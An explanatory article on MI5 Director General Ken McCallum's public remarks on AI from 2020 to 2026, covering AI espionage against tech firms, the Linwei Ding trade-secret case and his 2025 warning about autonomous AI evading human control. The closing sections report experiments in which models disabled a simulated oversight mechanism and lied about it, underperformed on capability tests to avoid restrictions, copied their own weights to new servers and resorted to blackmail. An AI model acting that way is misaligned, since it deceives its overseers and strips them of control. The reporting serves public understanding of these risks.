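# Ken McCallum on artificial intelligence: the MI5 chief's public warnings, 2020 to 2026

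## MI5, its Director General and the threat updates of 2020 to 2024

Sir Ken McCallum has been Director General of MI5 since April 2020. MI5, formally the Security Service, is Britain's domestic security agency, which counters terrorism, espionage and other covert threats inside the country. In most years its head gives a public speech, known as the threat update, on the dangers facing the United Kingdom. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a minor topic in these speeches up to 2024. In October 2025 McCallum spoke of AI systems as a possible danger in their own right, and in October 2026 he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5.

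McCallum's statements about AI matter because of his position. He runs the operations of MI5, an agency of some 5,000 people that holds secret intelligence on what spies and terrorists are doing. A new subject in his speeches may therefore mean that part of the agency has started working on it. Because the intelligence is secret, his claims are hard for outsiders to check.

### What MI5 does and does not do

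MI5 mostly investigates people. Its officers recruit informants, follow suspects and, with a warrant, plant microphones. They have no power of arrest, so they depend on the police to bring a case to court. MI5 also has a protective arm, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (since 2023 the National Protective Security Authority), which advises power stations, companies and universities on making themselves harder to attack.

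MI5 has two sister agencies, MI6 and GCHQ. MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence abroad. Professional Security's *MI6 chief speaks* reports a speech in which its chief said that it recruits agents "in the most dangerous organisations in the world". GCHQ intercepts communications and specialises in cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. GCHQ's director Keast-Butler (2024) explained in *CYBERUK 2024* that the NCSC combines GCHQ's technical expertise with its intelligence so that citizens and businesses can protect their data. The agencies' work overlaps, but roughly, a foreign hacking group that uses AI to break into British networks is a matter for GCHQ and the NCSC, while a foreign spy who cultivates an engineer at a British AI company is a matter for MI5. Testing AI models for serious risks is mainly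 the job of a separate government body, the AI Security Institute.

McCallum spent his first ten years in MI5 on terrorism in Northern Ireland, but he also has a background in technology. He has a mathematics degree from the University of Glasgow, and according to his official biography, *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, he led MI5's early cyber security work and, after the 2012 Olympics, was seconded to the business department to lead on digital issues. BBC News' *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020) added that from 2018 he had spent part of his time on new technology and AI. He can speak from direct knowledge about what MI5 does with software or what foreign spies try to steal, but he is not an AI researcher and has to rely on specialists for how future AI systems might behave.

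### What a threat update is for

The law requires the Director General to report every year to the Home Secretary and the Prime Minister. McCallum explained the purpose of the separate public speech in his 2021 address, which MI5 published in full as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021). He said people deserve to know what shapes MI5's priorities because the threats increasingly affect ordinary lives. He also wanted to attract recruits and gain public recognition for staff who cannot be named.

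McCallum also used the speeches to lobby. In 2021 he argued for new laws against foreign agents and for access to encrypted messages, and in 2022 he backed the National Security Bill then before Parliament. MI5 has its own interests when it chooses what to disclose in a threat update, and it keeps most of its material secret. If McCallum did not mention AI in an early speech, it follows that he did not think it worth a public warning that year, but MI5 may still have had people working on it.

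### Three ways AI comes into the speeches

AI appears first of all as a tool. A terrorist might use it to produce propaganda, and a hostile state might use it to find weaknesses in a computer network. Specialists call this misuse risk, meaning harm done by people using AI, for example in cyber attacks or weapons development. MI5 also uses AI to search the information it collects.

Knowledge of how to build AI has commercial and military value, and foreign governments can also try to steal it through hacking, recruitment, investment or research partnerships. MI5 classes such theft as a state threat, its term for covert hostile acts by foreign governments, which also include sabotage, political interference and assassination plots.

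Finally, AI may itself be a danger. In October 2025, McCallum said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). The fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. This fear stems from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making advanced AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and interests. Developers train a modern system by strengthening behaviour that scores well, rather than writing out its aims line by line. What the system learns can differ from what they wanted in ways that show up only in new situations. If the system also carries out long tasks with little supervision, the mismatch can do damage before anyone notices.

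This difference matters a great deal in practice to a security service. People commit misuse and theft, and MI5 has spent a century learning to find such people, watch them and turn them into informants, but there may be no culprit when an AI system escapes control.

### October 2020: AI as a labour-saving device

McCallum gave his first public address as Director General on 14 October 2020 and briefed reporters the same day. Most of the address was about terrorism. According to HSToday, he said that tens of thousands of people in Britain were committed to Islamist extremism, and that eight of the 27 late-stage attack plots that MI5 and the police had stopped since 2017 came from the extreme right. On state threats, he compared Russia to bad weather and China to a changing climate. He mentioned technology briefly, as a tool for terrorists that can also give MI5 an advantage.

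He said more about AI to the reporters, all of it about MI5's own work. The fullest quotations are in HuffPost UK's *MI5 Chief Warns Of Growing Far-Right Terror Threat*. One use was monitoring surveillance footage. A hidden camera may film a closed door for hours, and software can alert an officer when it opens. Other uses were translating large amounts of text and searching the laptops and phones of people under arrest, which often hold terabytes of data. The police could hold a terrorism suspect for only 14 days, as BBC News pointed out, so investigators had little time to find evidence that would stand up in court. Image-recognition software could find photographs of guns or Islamic State flags far faster than a person could.

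In these modest uses, a machine narrows down the material and a person reviews the rest. McCallum's fourth example was more ambitious. He noted that large companies now predicted human behaviour as a business, and said some of their methods could help MI5 judge what a small minority of people were likely to do. "We are not interested in predictions of everyone's behaviour," he said.

He did not go into a problem with this kind of prediction, which is that plotters are so rare that even a fairly accurate program could flag mostly other people. If 30 out of 30,000 people with extremist views were planning an attack (both figures are invented for illustration), a program that correctly flagged 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 27 plotters and about 1,500 other people. Investigators might still use it to decide where to look first, but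 they could not use it to decide whom to arrest.

It is unclear how much of this MI5 was already doing in 2020. HuffPost UK described AI as "now crucial" to searching seized devices, whereas Police Professional's *Terrorists look for different targets as coronavirus cuts crowds* (2020) said it was only "being considered" for evidence, translation and camera footage. McCallum's remarks fit either account, since he told reporters that AI had "massive applicability" to MI5's business but gave no case in which it had stopped a plot. MI5's *DG talks technology with Financial Times* reports that his predecessor, Sir Andrew Parker, had already told the newspaper in January 2020 that the agency must find ways to exploit private industry's technology.

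### July 2021: encryption, and no AI

McCallum did not mention AI in his update of 14 July 2021. He put state threats first, ahead of terrorism, and named Russia, China and Iran as the main sources. He said foreign spies had made more than 10,000 disguised approaches to people in Britain through professional networking sites. He also said that universities were losing discoveries to theft, and that ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) could shut down a hospital. He reported 29 late-stage terrorist plots stopped in four years, ten of them from the extreme right.

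McCallum did argue about end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. He called Facebook's plan to extend it a gift to terrorists. The head of WhatsApp, Will Cathcart, had called government objections "Orwellian" and compared them to a demand for a camera in every living room. McCallum replied that MI5 already needs a warrant, approved by a minister and a judge, to monitor a real living room, and that he wanted companies to honour the same kind of warrant online. He denied that this meant a "back door". The two sides disagree about whether a company can give the authorities such access without weakening protection for everybody else. McCallum did not try to settle that technical question, but said that the companies had solved harder problems.

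Two other passages touch on subjects close to AI, without going into detail. He expected to "say more on science and technology" in the months ahead, since it gave MI5 its edge but was also opening up new vulnerabilities. He also described a new Counter Terrorism Operations Centre, shared with the police and other agencies, that would bring together new flows of data.

At the end of the speech, after covering threats from hostile states to teenage extremists, McCallum urged his audience to keep the dangers in proportion. He said they could kill people and ruin lives, but none of them could end ordinary life in Britain. That remark reads differently after 2025 because every threat he had listed had human beings behind it.

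### 2022: a target for theft, then silence again

McCallum next mentioned AI outside the annual series, on 6 July 2022, when he spoke at MI5's headquarters alongside Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, to warn business and university leaders about the Chinese Communist Party. He named AI twice in his half of the address (MI5, 2022). He said that anyone working in "cutting-edge tech, AI, advanced research or product development" probably had know-how that the Party wanted. Later he listed "data and AI" among the fields in which the government was examining foreign investments under the new National Security and Investment Act.

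In both places AI is one item in a list, and McCallum's detailed examples came from aviation and engineering. Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm, agreed in 2017 to transfer technology to a Chinese company in three stages. The buyer paid £3 million for the first, received more of the firm's intellectual property, and then abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. The buyer had needed no hacker or spy, and McCallum's point was that an AI start-up could also lose its work through an ordinary contract.

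Four months later, on 16 November 2022, he gave the annual update and again did not name AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the first part. European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, and MI5 judged over 400 of them to be spies. Since January, Iran had been behind at least ten threats to kidnap or kill people in Britain, and China was harassing its critics abroad. The number of late-stage terrorist plots stopped since 2017 had reached 37.

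In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), McCallum came closest to discussing AI in a short passage on data. He said MI5 was trying to improve how it obtains and analyses data, had formed a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and valued its data scientists as highly as the officers who run agents. He did not say what the partnership had produced. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

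### No update in 2023, and the speech of October 2024

McCallum appears to have given no separate annual update in 2023. Jersey Evening Post's *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat* placed his next update, in October 2024, "less than two years after" his earlier warning about hostile states, which fits November 2022. MI5 called the threat update "annual" on its web pages for 2021 and 2022, but "latest" in *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024). His main public appearance in 2023 was at the October summit in California of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where he spoke about the theft of emerging technology.

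The speech of 8 October 2024 was again about terrorism and state threats. MI5 and the police had stopped 43 late-stage plots since March 2017, and 13 per cent of those under investigation for terrorism were under 18. State threat investigations had risen by 48 per cent in a year. McCallum said Russia's military intelligence agency was on a mission to cause "mayhem", often using hired criminals, and MI5 had responded to 20 potentially lethal Iranian-backed plots since January 2022. Counter Terror Business' *MI5 Director General gives annual threat update* noted that he also returned to encryption and the need for lawful access alongside privacy.

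McCallum discussed AI after the passage on China. *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a summary by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, reports him saying that MI5 both protects the country's technological edge and makes use of it. He said MI5 uses AI, "lawfully and ethically", to detect threats in very large amounts of information, and cloud computing to give its officers faster access to what they need. Privacy-enhancing techniques allow MI5 and private companies to work together without either side sharing more than necessary. He did not name the techniques, but a typical one lets two organisations find the entries their databases have in common without revealing the rest to each other.

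This statement is firmer than the 2020 briefing but less detailed. It makes clear that MI5 was using AI, not just considering it, but omits the closed door and the seized phones. The public cannot test his assurance that this is done "lawfully and ethically". He did not give error rates or say what happens when the software picks out the wrong person. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, which scrutinise MI5, are better placed to ask.

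techUK, whose members would have had good reason to notice, reported no warning in the speech about what terrorists or hostile states might do with AI. Neither did Counter Terror Business or the Jersey Evening Post. McCallum spoke often in these years about the internet as a place where extremists find one another and foreign states spread disinformation, but in the updates of 2021 and 2022 he did not connect either problem to AI. By the end of 2024 he had told the public that MI5 found AI useful and that China wanted Britain's expertise in it. The possibility that an AI system might itself become a threat had played no part in the updates of 2021 and 2022, and the press accounts of 2020 and 2024 contain no trace of it.

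## The October 2023 Five Eyes summit on protecting technology from espionage

On 17 October 2023 McCallum appeared at Stanford University with the heads of the other four Five Eyes security services to warn that foreign states, above all China, were stealing new technology. He also explained why he thought AI mattered, which he had not done in his 2022 address to business leaders.

### Five agency heads on one stage

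Christopher Wray of the FBI invited McCallum, Mike Burgess of Australia, David Vigneault of Canada and Andrew Hampton of New Zealand to the summit, according to *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023), by New Zealand's security service, NZSIS. The group posed for a photograph in Palo Alto on 16 October and appeared on stage the next day at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. Its director, the former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, asked the questions. The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023) reported an audience of more than 450. The agency heads also held a closed session with entrepreneurs and investors, according to the BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*.

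The five agency heads often meet in private, but Wray said that appearing in public together was new (Hoover Institution transcript, 2023). For most of its history, MI5 protected government and military secrets and knew who held them. AI research takes place in university laboratories and young companies, where many people had never imagined that a security service had any business with them. The agency heads therefore had a practical reason to speak publicly. McCallum told these people that "geopolitics is certainly interested in you", whether or not they were interested in it.

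McCallum and Wray had tried this approach in their joint address of July 2022, which MI5 called "unprecedented". McCallum said then that MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018 and planned to grow as much again (quoted in HKFP, *MI5, FBI chiefs warn over China in rare joint address*, 2022). He told the executives in the room that most of what China wanted was theirs, not MI5's.

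### What McCallum argued, and what the others did

McCallum made his main claim in a written statement in *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, published by NPSA, MI5's protective arm. He said that states which lead in AI, quantum computing (using quantum physics to do some calculations far faster) and synthetic biology (redesigning living things) "will have the power to shape all our futures". He told the BBC that these technologies were starting to change the world in fundamental ways, and that authoritarian states were "laser-focused" on the opportunities.

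The argument is incomplete, because stealing a technology is not enough to lead in it. Stolen designs go out of date, and a thief needs people who can understand and improve them. Burgess came closest to addressing this when he said the harm grows once China combines stolen intellectual property with expertise it has acquired by other means, such as academic exchanges and joint ventures.

McCallum was milder than his colleagues. He saw no point in "foaming with moral outrage" because states look for advantage. Burgess called China's theft of intellectual property "unprecedented in human history", and Wray said there was no greater threat to innovation than the Chinese government. McCallum told the BBC of a campaign on "a pretty epic scale", but his written statement named no country, as The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023) noted.

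Wray also went into more detail about how criminals and spies use AI. He said it could find weaknesses in software, write the code to exploit them and imitate a child's voice in a fake kidnapping call. He said AI was already making less skilled attackers as capable as skilled ones, and would soon make the skilled ones more dangerous. McCallum, reluctant to "give good ideas to bad people", said only that AI might, sooner than people expected, give adversaries new ideas and "new access to dangerous knowledge". He told the BBC that AI, together with the data China has collected, could make political interference far more effective. His annual updates of 2021 and 2022 had not contained such warnings about the misuse of AI.

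He also said that MI5 uses AI to translate speech from thousands of hours of hidden-microphone recordings and pick out passages that may be clues, which he described as "not right at the cutting edge". Burgess raised the limits of such work, saying that scanning every face in the country would make his agency's job easier but might lead the public to question its right to operate. He said he was not asking to do it.

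### How the alleged theft works

A foreign intelligence officer can make first contact through a professional networking site such as LinkedIn, posing as a recruiter or consultant. The officer may offer well-paid consultancy work, according to a University of Portsmouth article on an MI5-backed app for checking such contacts. The first task might be harmless, such as writing a short paper on the state of the field, and more sensitive requests might follow. McCallum said in 2022 that Chinese intelligence works slowly and patiently, and that few of its targets realised they were targets.

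Investors may also get to see a start-up's code and plans. The BBC reported that in the previous year MI5 had seen more than 20 cases of Chinese companies considering or trying to gain access to sensitive British technology, through investment or other means, while hiding China's full role. They often did this through complicated company structures, and at least two were trying to avoid legally required scrutiny. MI5 and its allies also disrupted the purchase of a British technology company with links to military supply chains.

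Universities routinely share research, so results can legally go abroad through a joint project. But the BBC reported that a Chinese company had apparently acquired stolen research data from a leading British university, and that others had apparently tried to get around the management controls at two more institutions.

Wray said that China recruits insiders who already have access at companies and research institutions. He also criticised the abuse of talent plans, Chinese government schemes that encourage scientists and engineers to bring their skills to China. He saw nothing wrong with the schemes themselves, but said they could be used to steal research that American taxpayers had funded.

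Hackers can steal a company's technology without help from an insider. Wray claimed that China's hacking programme was larger than those of all other major nations combined. AI companies are attractive targets because so much of their value is stored in files. The most valuable files may be those containing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the system responds. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without having paid to train it.

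A single company may face several of these at once. *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes Wray as speaking of "a web of techniques".

### What the figures count

McCallum told the BBC that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites. RUSI called this an "unprecedented assertion". The figure does not measure how many people replied or gave anything away, and McCallum did not say how many of those approached worked on AI.

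The BBC described the 2023 figure as double the one McCallum gave in 2021, but the two do not measure quite the same thing. The 2021 figure of 10,000 covered approaches by spies of any country, over five years according to HSToday. The 2023 figure covered China alone, and the BBC gave no period for it. The increase could come from more approaches, better detection or both.

The BBC also reported that tens of thousands of British companies were potentially at risk. That seems to be an estimate of how many have something worth taking, not how many have lost anything. The 20 or so cases of hidden Chinese involvement are more concrete, though in some of them the companies were only considering a move. The sevenfold rise in investigations could come partly from MI5 putting more officers onto China, which would lead to more cases even if the threat stayed the same.

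### China's denial and the problem of evidence

China denies the accusations. After the 2022 address, its embassy in London called them "completely groundless" and the cases "pure shadow chasing", and said the two agencies were smearing China to cover up their own misdeeds. In reply to earlier British allegations about hacking, Beijing credited China's scientific progress to "the wisdom and hard work of the Chinese people", The Record reported. The Record also noted that in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

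Outsiders have little basis for judging the claim or the denial, because MI5 has not published the evidence behind its totals and China would presumably deny the charge whether or not it was true. Burgess conceded that all nations spy, so the dispute is over scale and commercial purpose.

A trial lets the defence challenge such claims. According to City AM's *MI5 warned Whitehall China uses LinkedIn to spy on MPs*, Britain's Crown Prosecution Service dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China before their case reached trial. It did so because it could not get the government to confirm that China was a threat to national security, which a conviction required. American prosecutors did take a case of alleged AI theft to a verdict.

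### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied confidential documents about the supercomputers Google uses to train large AI models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

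He copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the prosecutors' total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, while the Justice Department's announcement gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages.

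During the same months, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a company in China, and then founded his own there, Zhisuan. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives both names. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing power to "the international level". That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

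Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for theft, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. When Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the charges, he ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

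On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the convictions, Judge Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He doubted the espionage case because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, after the copying that prosecutors had presented as theft ended in April. He also saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

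On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

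The case supports what the agency heads said about insiders, since one engineer used ordinary office software to take detailed plans for some of the world's most advanced AI machinery. It does not support the claim that the Chinese state is behind such thefts, although a security service can reasonably issue a warning on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. The talent plan also suggests an intermediate possibility, that a government that rewards people for bringing technology home may encourage theft without asking anyone to steal.

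### The five principles, applied to one start-up

The agencies' advice to companies was a set of five principles of Secure Innovation. When Rice asked McCallum on stage what they were, he sent the audience to the website and said that reeling them off would be a poor use of her time. They are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose twelve people leave a British university to found a company whose AI model finds cracks in aircraft engine parts from ultrasound scans. (The company and its details are invented.)

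The first principle is "Know the Threats". The founders work out who might want the model and how they would try to get it. Rival manufacturers would be interested, and a foreign air force might be too. The chief engineer should therefore check a flattering message from an unknown consultancy before answering it.

Under "Secure your Environment", they put one person in charge of security and list the assets they most need to protect: the model's weights, the labelled scans and the training code. They restrict access to these and set up an alert for large uploads to personal accounts, the method Ding used to get his files out.

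"Secure your Products" means building in protection from the start. The company could keep the model on its own servers and have customers send their scans, so no customer holds the weights.

"Secure your Partnerships" applies when, for example, a fund offers £2 million for a fifth of a company. The founders find out whose money it is and whether the government has to clear the deal. Until they know both, they show the fund their accounts but not their code.

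The last principle, "Secure your Growth", applies once the company hires 30 more people or opens an office abroad. The company vets new staff, gives them only the access their jobs require, and finds out what a foreign government could legally force the new office to hand over.

Most of this advice is cheap to follow, and all of it is voluntary. McCallum said it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5 should be. The advice is hardest to follow for a founder with six weeks' cash left and only one willing investor, whose backers are unclear. Good advice may persuade her to refuse the money, but she will still need to find funding elsewhere.

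### Open research and suspicion by origin

Openness is part of how universities work. McCallum said it would be "crazy" to try to close that down, but that a university probably did not want the Chinese army sponsoring a PhD student in advanced robotics. He cited a survey about Trusted Research, an existing British campaign of security advice for academics. It found that 84 per cent of the universities that had received the guidance had adjusted how they made decisions.

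He offered the number as a sign of success, but it does not show how the universities' decisions changed. The 84 per cent would include both a university that dropped a project with military backing and one that turned away a harmless applicant. Vigneault said his service does not tell Canadian universities whom to hire. He also said Canada now had security guidelines for its research funding councils. A university that depends on those councils for grants may find such advice hard to ignore.

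Rice asked Wray about early efforts that had seemed to treat ethnic background as grounds for suspicion. He replied that the threat was the Chinese government and the Communist Party, not the Chinese people, and that Chinese Americans were often the victims. He described a student at an American university who spoke up for the Tiananmen Square protesters. Within a day, Chinese security officers had visited the student's family in China. Burgess and Vigneault also said their concern was not with Chinese people.

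Vigneault had said earlier in the discussion that Chinese law could force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to help China's intelligence services. A university that took this literally would have a reason to be wary of every researcher of Chinese descent, however loyal. McCallum did not address this on stage. In his robotics example, the problem was the student's sponsor, whatever the student's origin. That is a fairer test, but it works only if the university can find out who the sponsor is.

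The Ding case prompted the same unease. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But Eslinger (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* that he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

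### What followed in Britain

The NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre published updated Secure Innovation guidance for British start-ups at the time of the summit. They wrote it with people from the technology sector, and it covers investment, supply chains, travel and cloud computing. In April 2024 McCallum repeated the warning to the heads of leading research universities at a private briefing.

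The approaches through LinkedIn continued. In November 2025 MI5 issued an "espionage alert" about Chinese nationals who were using the site to contact people "at scale" on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek. Ministers listed parliamentary staff, economists, think tank consultants and officials as targets, but not engineers. The alert named two of the recruiters, which gave the public something to check, unlike the figure of 20,000.

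## The October 2025 warning about autonomous AI

In his threat update on 16 October 2025, McCallum told an invited audience at Thames House, MI5's headquarters, that the security services had to think about AI systems that might act outside human control. He gave the subject about 150 words in a speech of roughly 2,750.

Most of the speech was about threats from people. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) reported that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020. The number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35 per cent in a year, and MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. According to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*, he had changed the text shortly before giving the speech to reflect the collapse of the China spy case and an attack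 on a Manchester synagogue in which two people died. He introduced AI near the end as "one last risk I can't ignore". The AI passage took up about a tenth of the speech, and half of it was about AI as a tool.

### The AI passage, in his order

McCallum began with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists "already try" to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and that states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks. He covered this in two sentences and named no group, election or attack. "Already try" leaves open whether the terrorists succeed. His claim about states is more definite, but he offered no more support for it.

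He then said AI can help MI5 search the images it has collected for one showing a gun, or suspects' messages for a phrase that reveals an assassination plot. In 2020 it had been unclear whether MI5 was already searching images this way, but he now said his teams "already use AI, ethically and responsibly", across their investigations.

McCallum then turned to the new subject. He said MI5 had to "scope out" the "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human oversight and control. An autonomous system pursues a task over many steps with little or no human direction. His wording was cautious. He called the risks potential and future, and scoping them out means finding out how big they are before deciding what to do about them.

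He then qualified the warning. He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scare-mongering", and that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, which is a weaker claim than saying they cannot happen. He also called himself "on the whole, a tech optimist", which was believable because he had just praised the software his investigators use. His warning is hard to read as a call to stop developing AI.

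"Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," McCallum said, but it could still cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how a system can go wrong without ill will. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place rather than collect a coin, but the two behaviours looked the same until the coin moved. In a more worrying example from the House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in an imaginary company, and the models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information. A security service does not need to settle whether a model "means" harm, because the damage would be the same either way.

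McCallum said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm. In English criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a risk and take it without good reason. The word suits his case because it requires awareness of a risk but not certainty about it. He did not accuse the companies that build AI of anything.

McCallum reported no incident in which an AI system had escaped control, and he did not estimate how likely one was or when it might happen. He asked for no legislation, powers or money, although he had used the same platform to lobby for legislation in 2021 and 2022. His only comments on action were that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI) to be "thinking deeply" about the years ahead, and that "We're on the case", but he did not say how many people were working on it.

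### The case for preparing early

McCallum did not set out his reasoning step by step. With the unspoken steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems that evade human control could do severe harm.
2. Nobody can rule this out, and AI is improving quickly.
3. Preparation takes time, so a security service that waits for proof may start too late.
4. Thinking about the problem now costs little.
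5. MI5 and its partners should therefore start now.

Much depends on the third step. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that by late 2025 agents could handle tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. If MI5 needed two years (an invented figure) to recruit, vet and train a specialist team, and the doubling continued at the same rate, the tasks would grow about elevenfold, to more than five hours. Agents passed five hours well before two years had gone by.

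The fourth step can also be illustrated with invented numbers. If a planning team costs £5 million and would reduce the damage from a £100 billion disaster by a tenth, it is worth paying for as long as the chance of the disaster is above one in 2,000. But the same calculation can justify preparing for almost anything if one imagines a large enough disaster, so the argument needs some evidence that the danger is real. It also supports cheap measures much better than expensive ones, so it would need further premises to justify banning a whole line of research.

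Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. McCallum's proposal largely avoids the first danger, since MI5 can discard a plan that turns out to be wrong.

### What experts agree on and dispute

An obvious objection to McCallum's warning is that it is speculative. He partly conceded this when he called the risks potential and future. The House of Lords Library wrote around the end of 2025 that experts agreed current AI systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. Bengio and colleagues, a group of more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, reached much the same view in a February 2026 report. This agreement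 is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the Library had relied heavily on the previous edition of that report.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control would require an AI system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave it the opportunity, such as access to a power grid or permission to move money. Experts disagree about all three. Some think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction plausible.

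Laboratory experiments offer evidence for both sides. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers presented files to one model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, a step that any real escape would probably involve.

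Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. But they weaken the argument that monitoring will catch the problem, because testers rely on models behaving the same way in a test as elsewhere, and models had begun to recognise tests. The evidence also predates December 2025. Bengio and colleagues were reassured that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, but this has since become less reassuring.

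McCallum claimed only that the possibility of disaster deserved some thought, and expert disagreement of this kind is a reason to think about it. The objection would be a problem for someone who claimed to know that disaster was coming.

### Present harms, and whether this is MI5's job

Another worry is that talk of future machines draws attention from harm that is already happening. Several peers raised such harms when the House of Lords debated McCallum's warning on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Foster spoke of young people who had taken their own lives after forming attachments to AI systems. Baroness Bennett doubted that large language models alone would ever reach human-level intelligence. She was more concerned about resilience, and described a power cut in Berlin days earlier, unrelated to AI, that had hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes.

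This is a weak criticism of the speech, since McCallum spent about 95 per cent of it on other things. It is stronger as a point about budgets, because MI5 was running near-record numbers of terrorism investigations, and a specialist who studies autonomous AI is not working on those. But some preparations for misbehaving AI, such as limiting what any software may do inside a power station, also help against human hackers. They don't protect a teenager attached to a chatbot, but that was never MI5's responsibility.

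Baroness Kidron made a more fundamental criticism. She said AI would evade control because people had "designed systems in which no one is responsible", and that it would not need to become suddenly clever to do so. She cited a £240 million defence contract with the American company Palantir as part of a pattern in which Britain comes to depend on technology it can neither inspect nor give up. Her worry resembles what the House of Lords Library calls passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI properly because it is too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human control. McCallum's word "evade" fits the active kind better, and his warning barely addressed the slower, passive kind.

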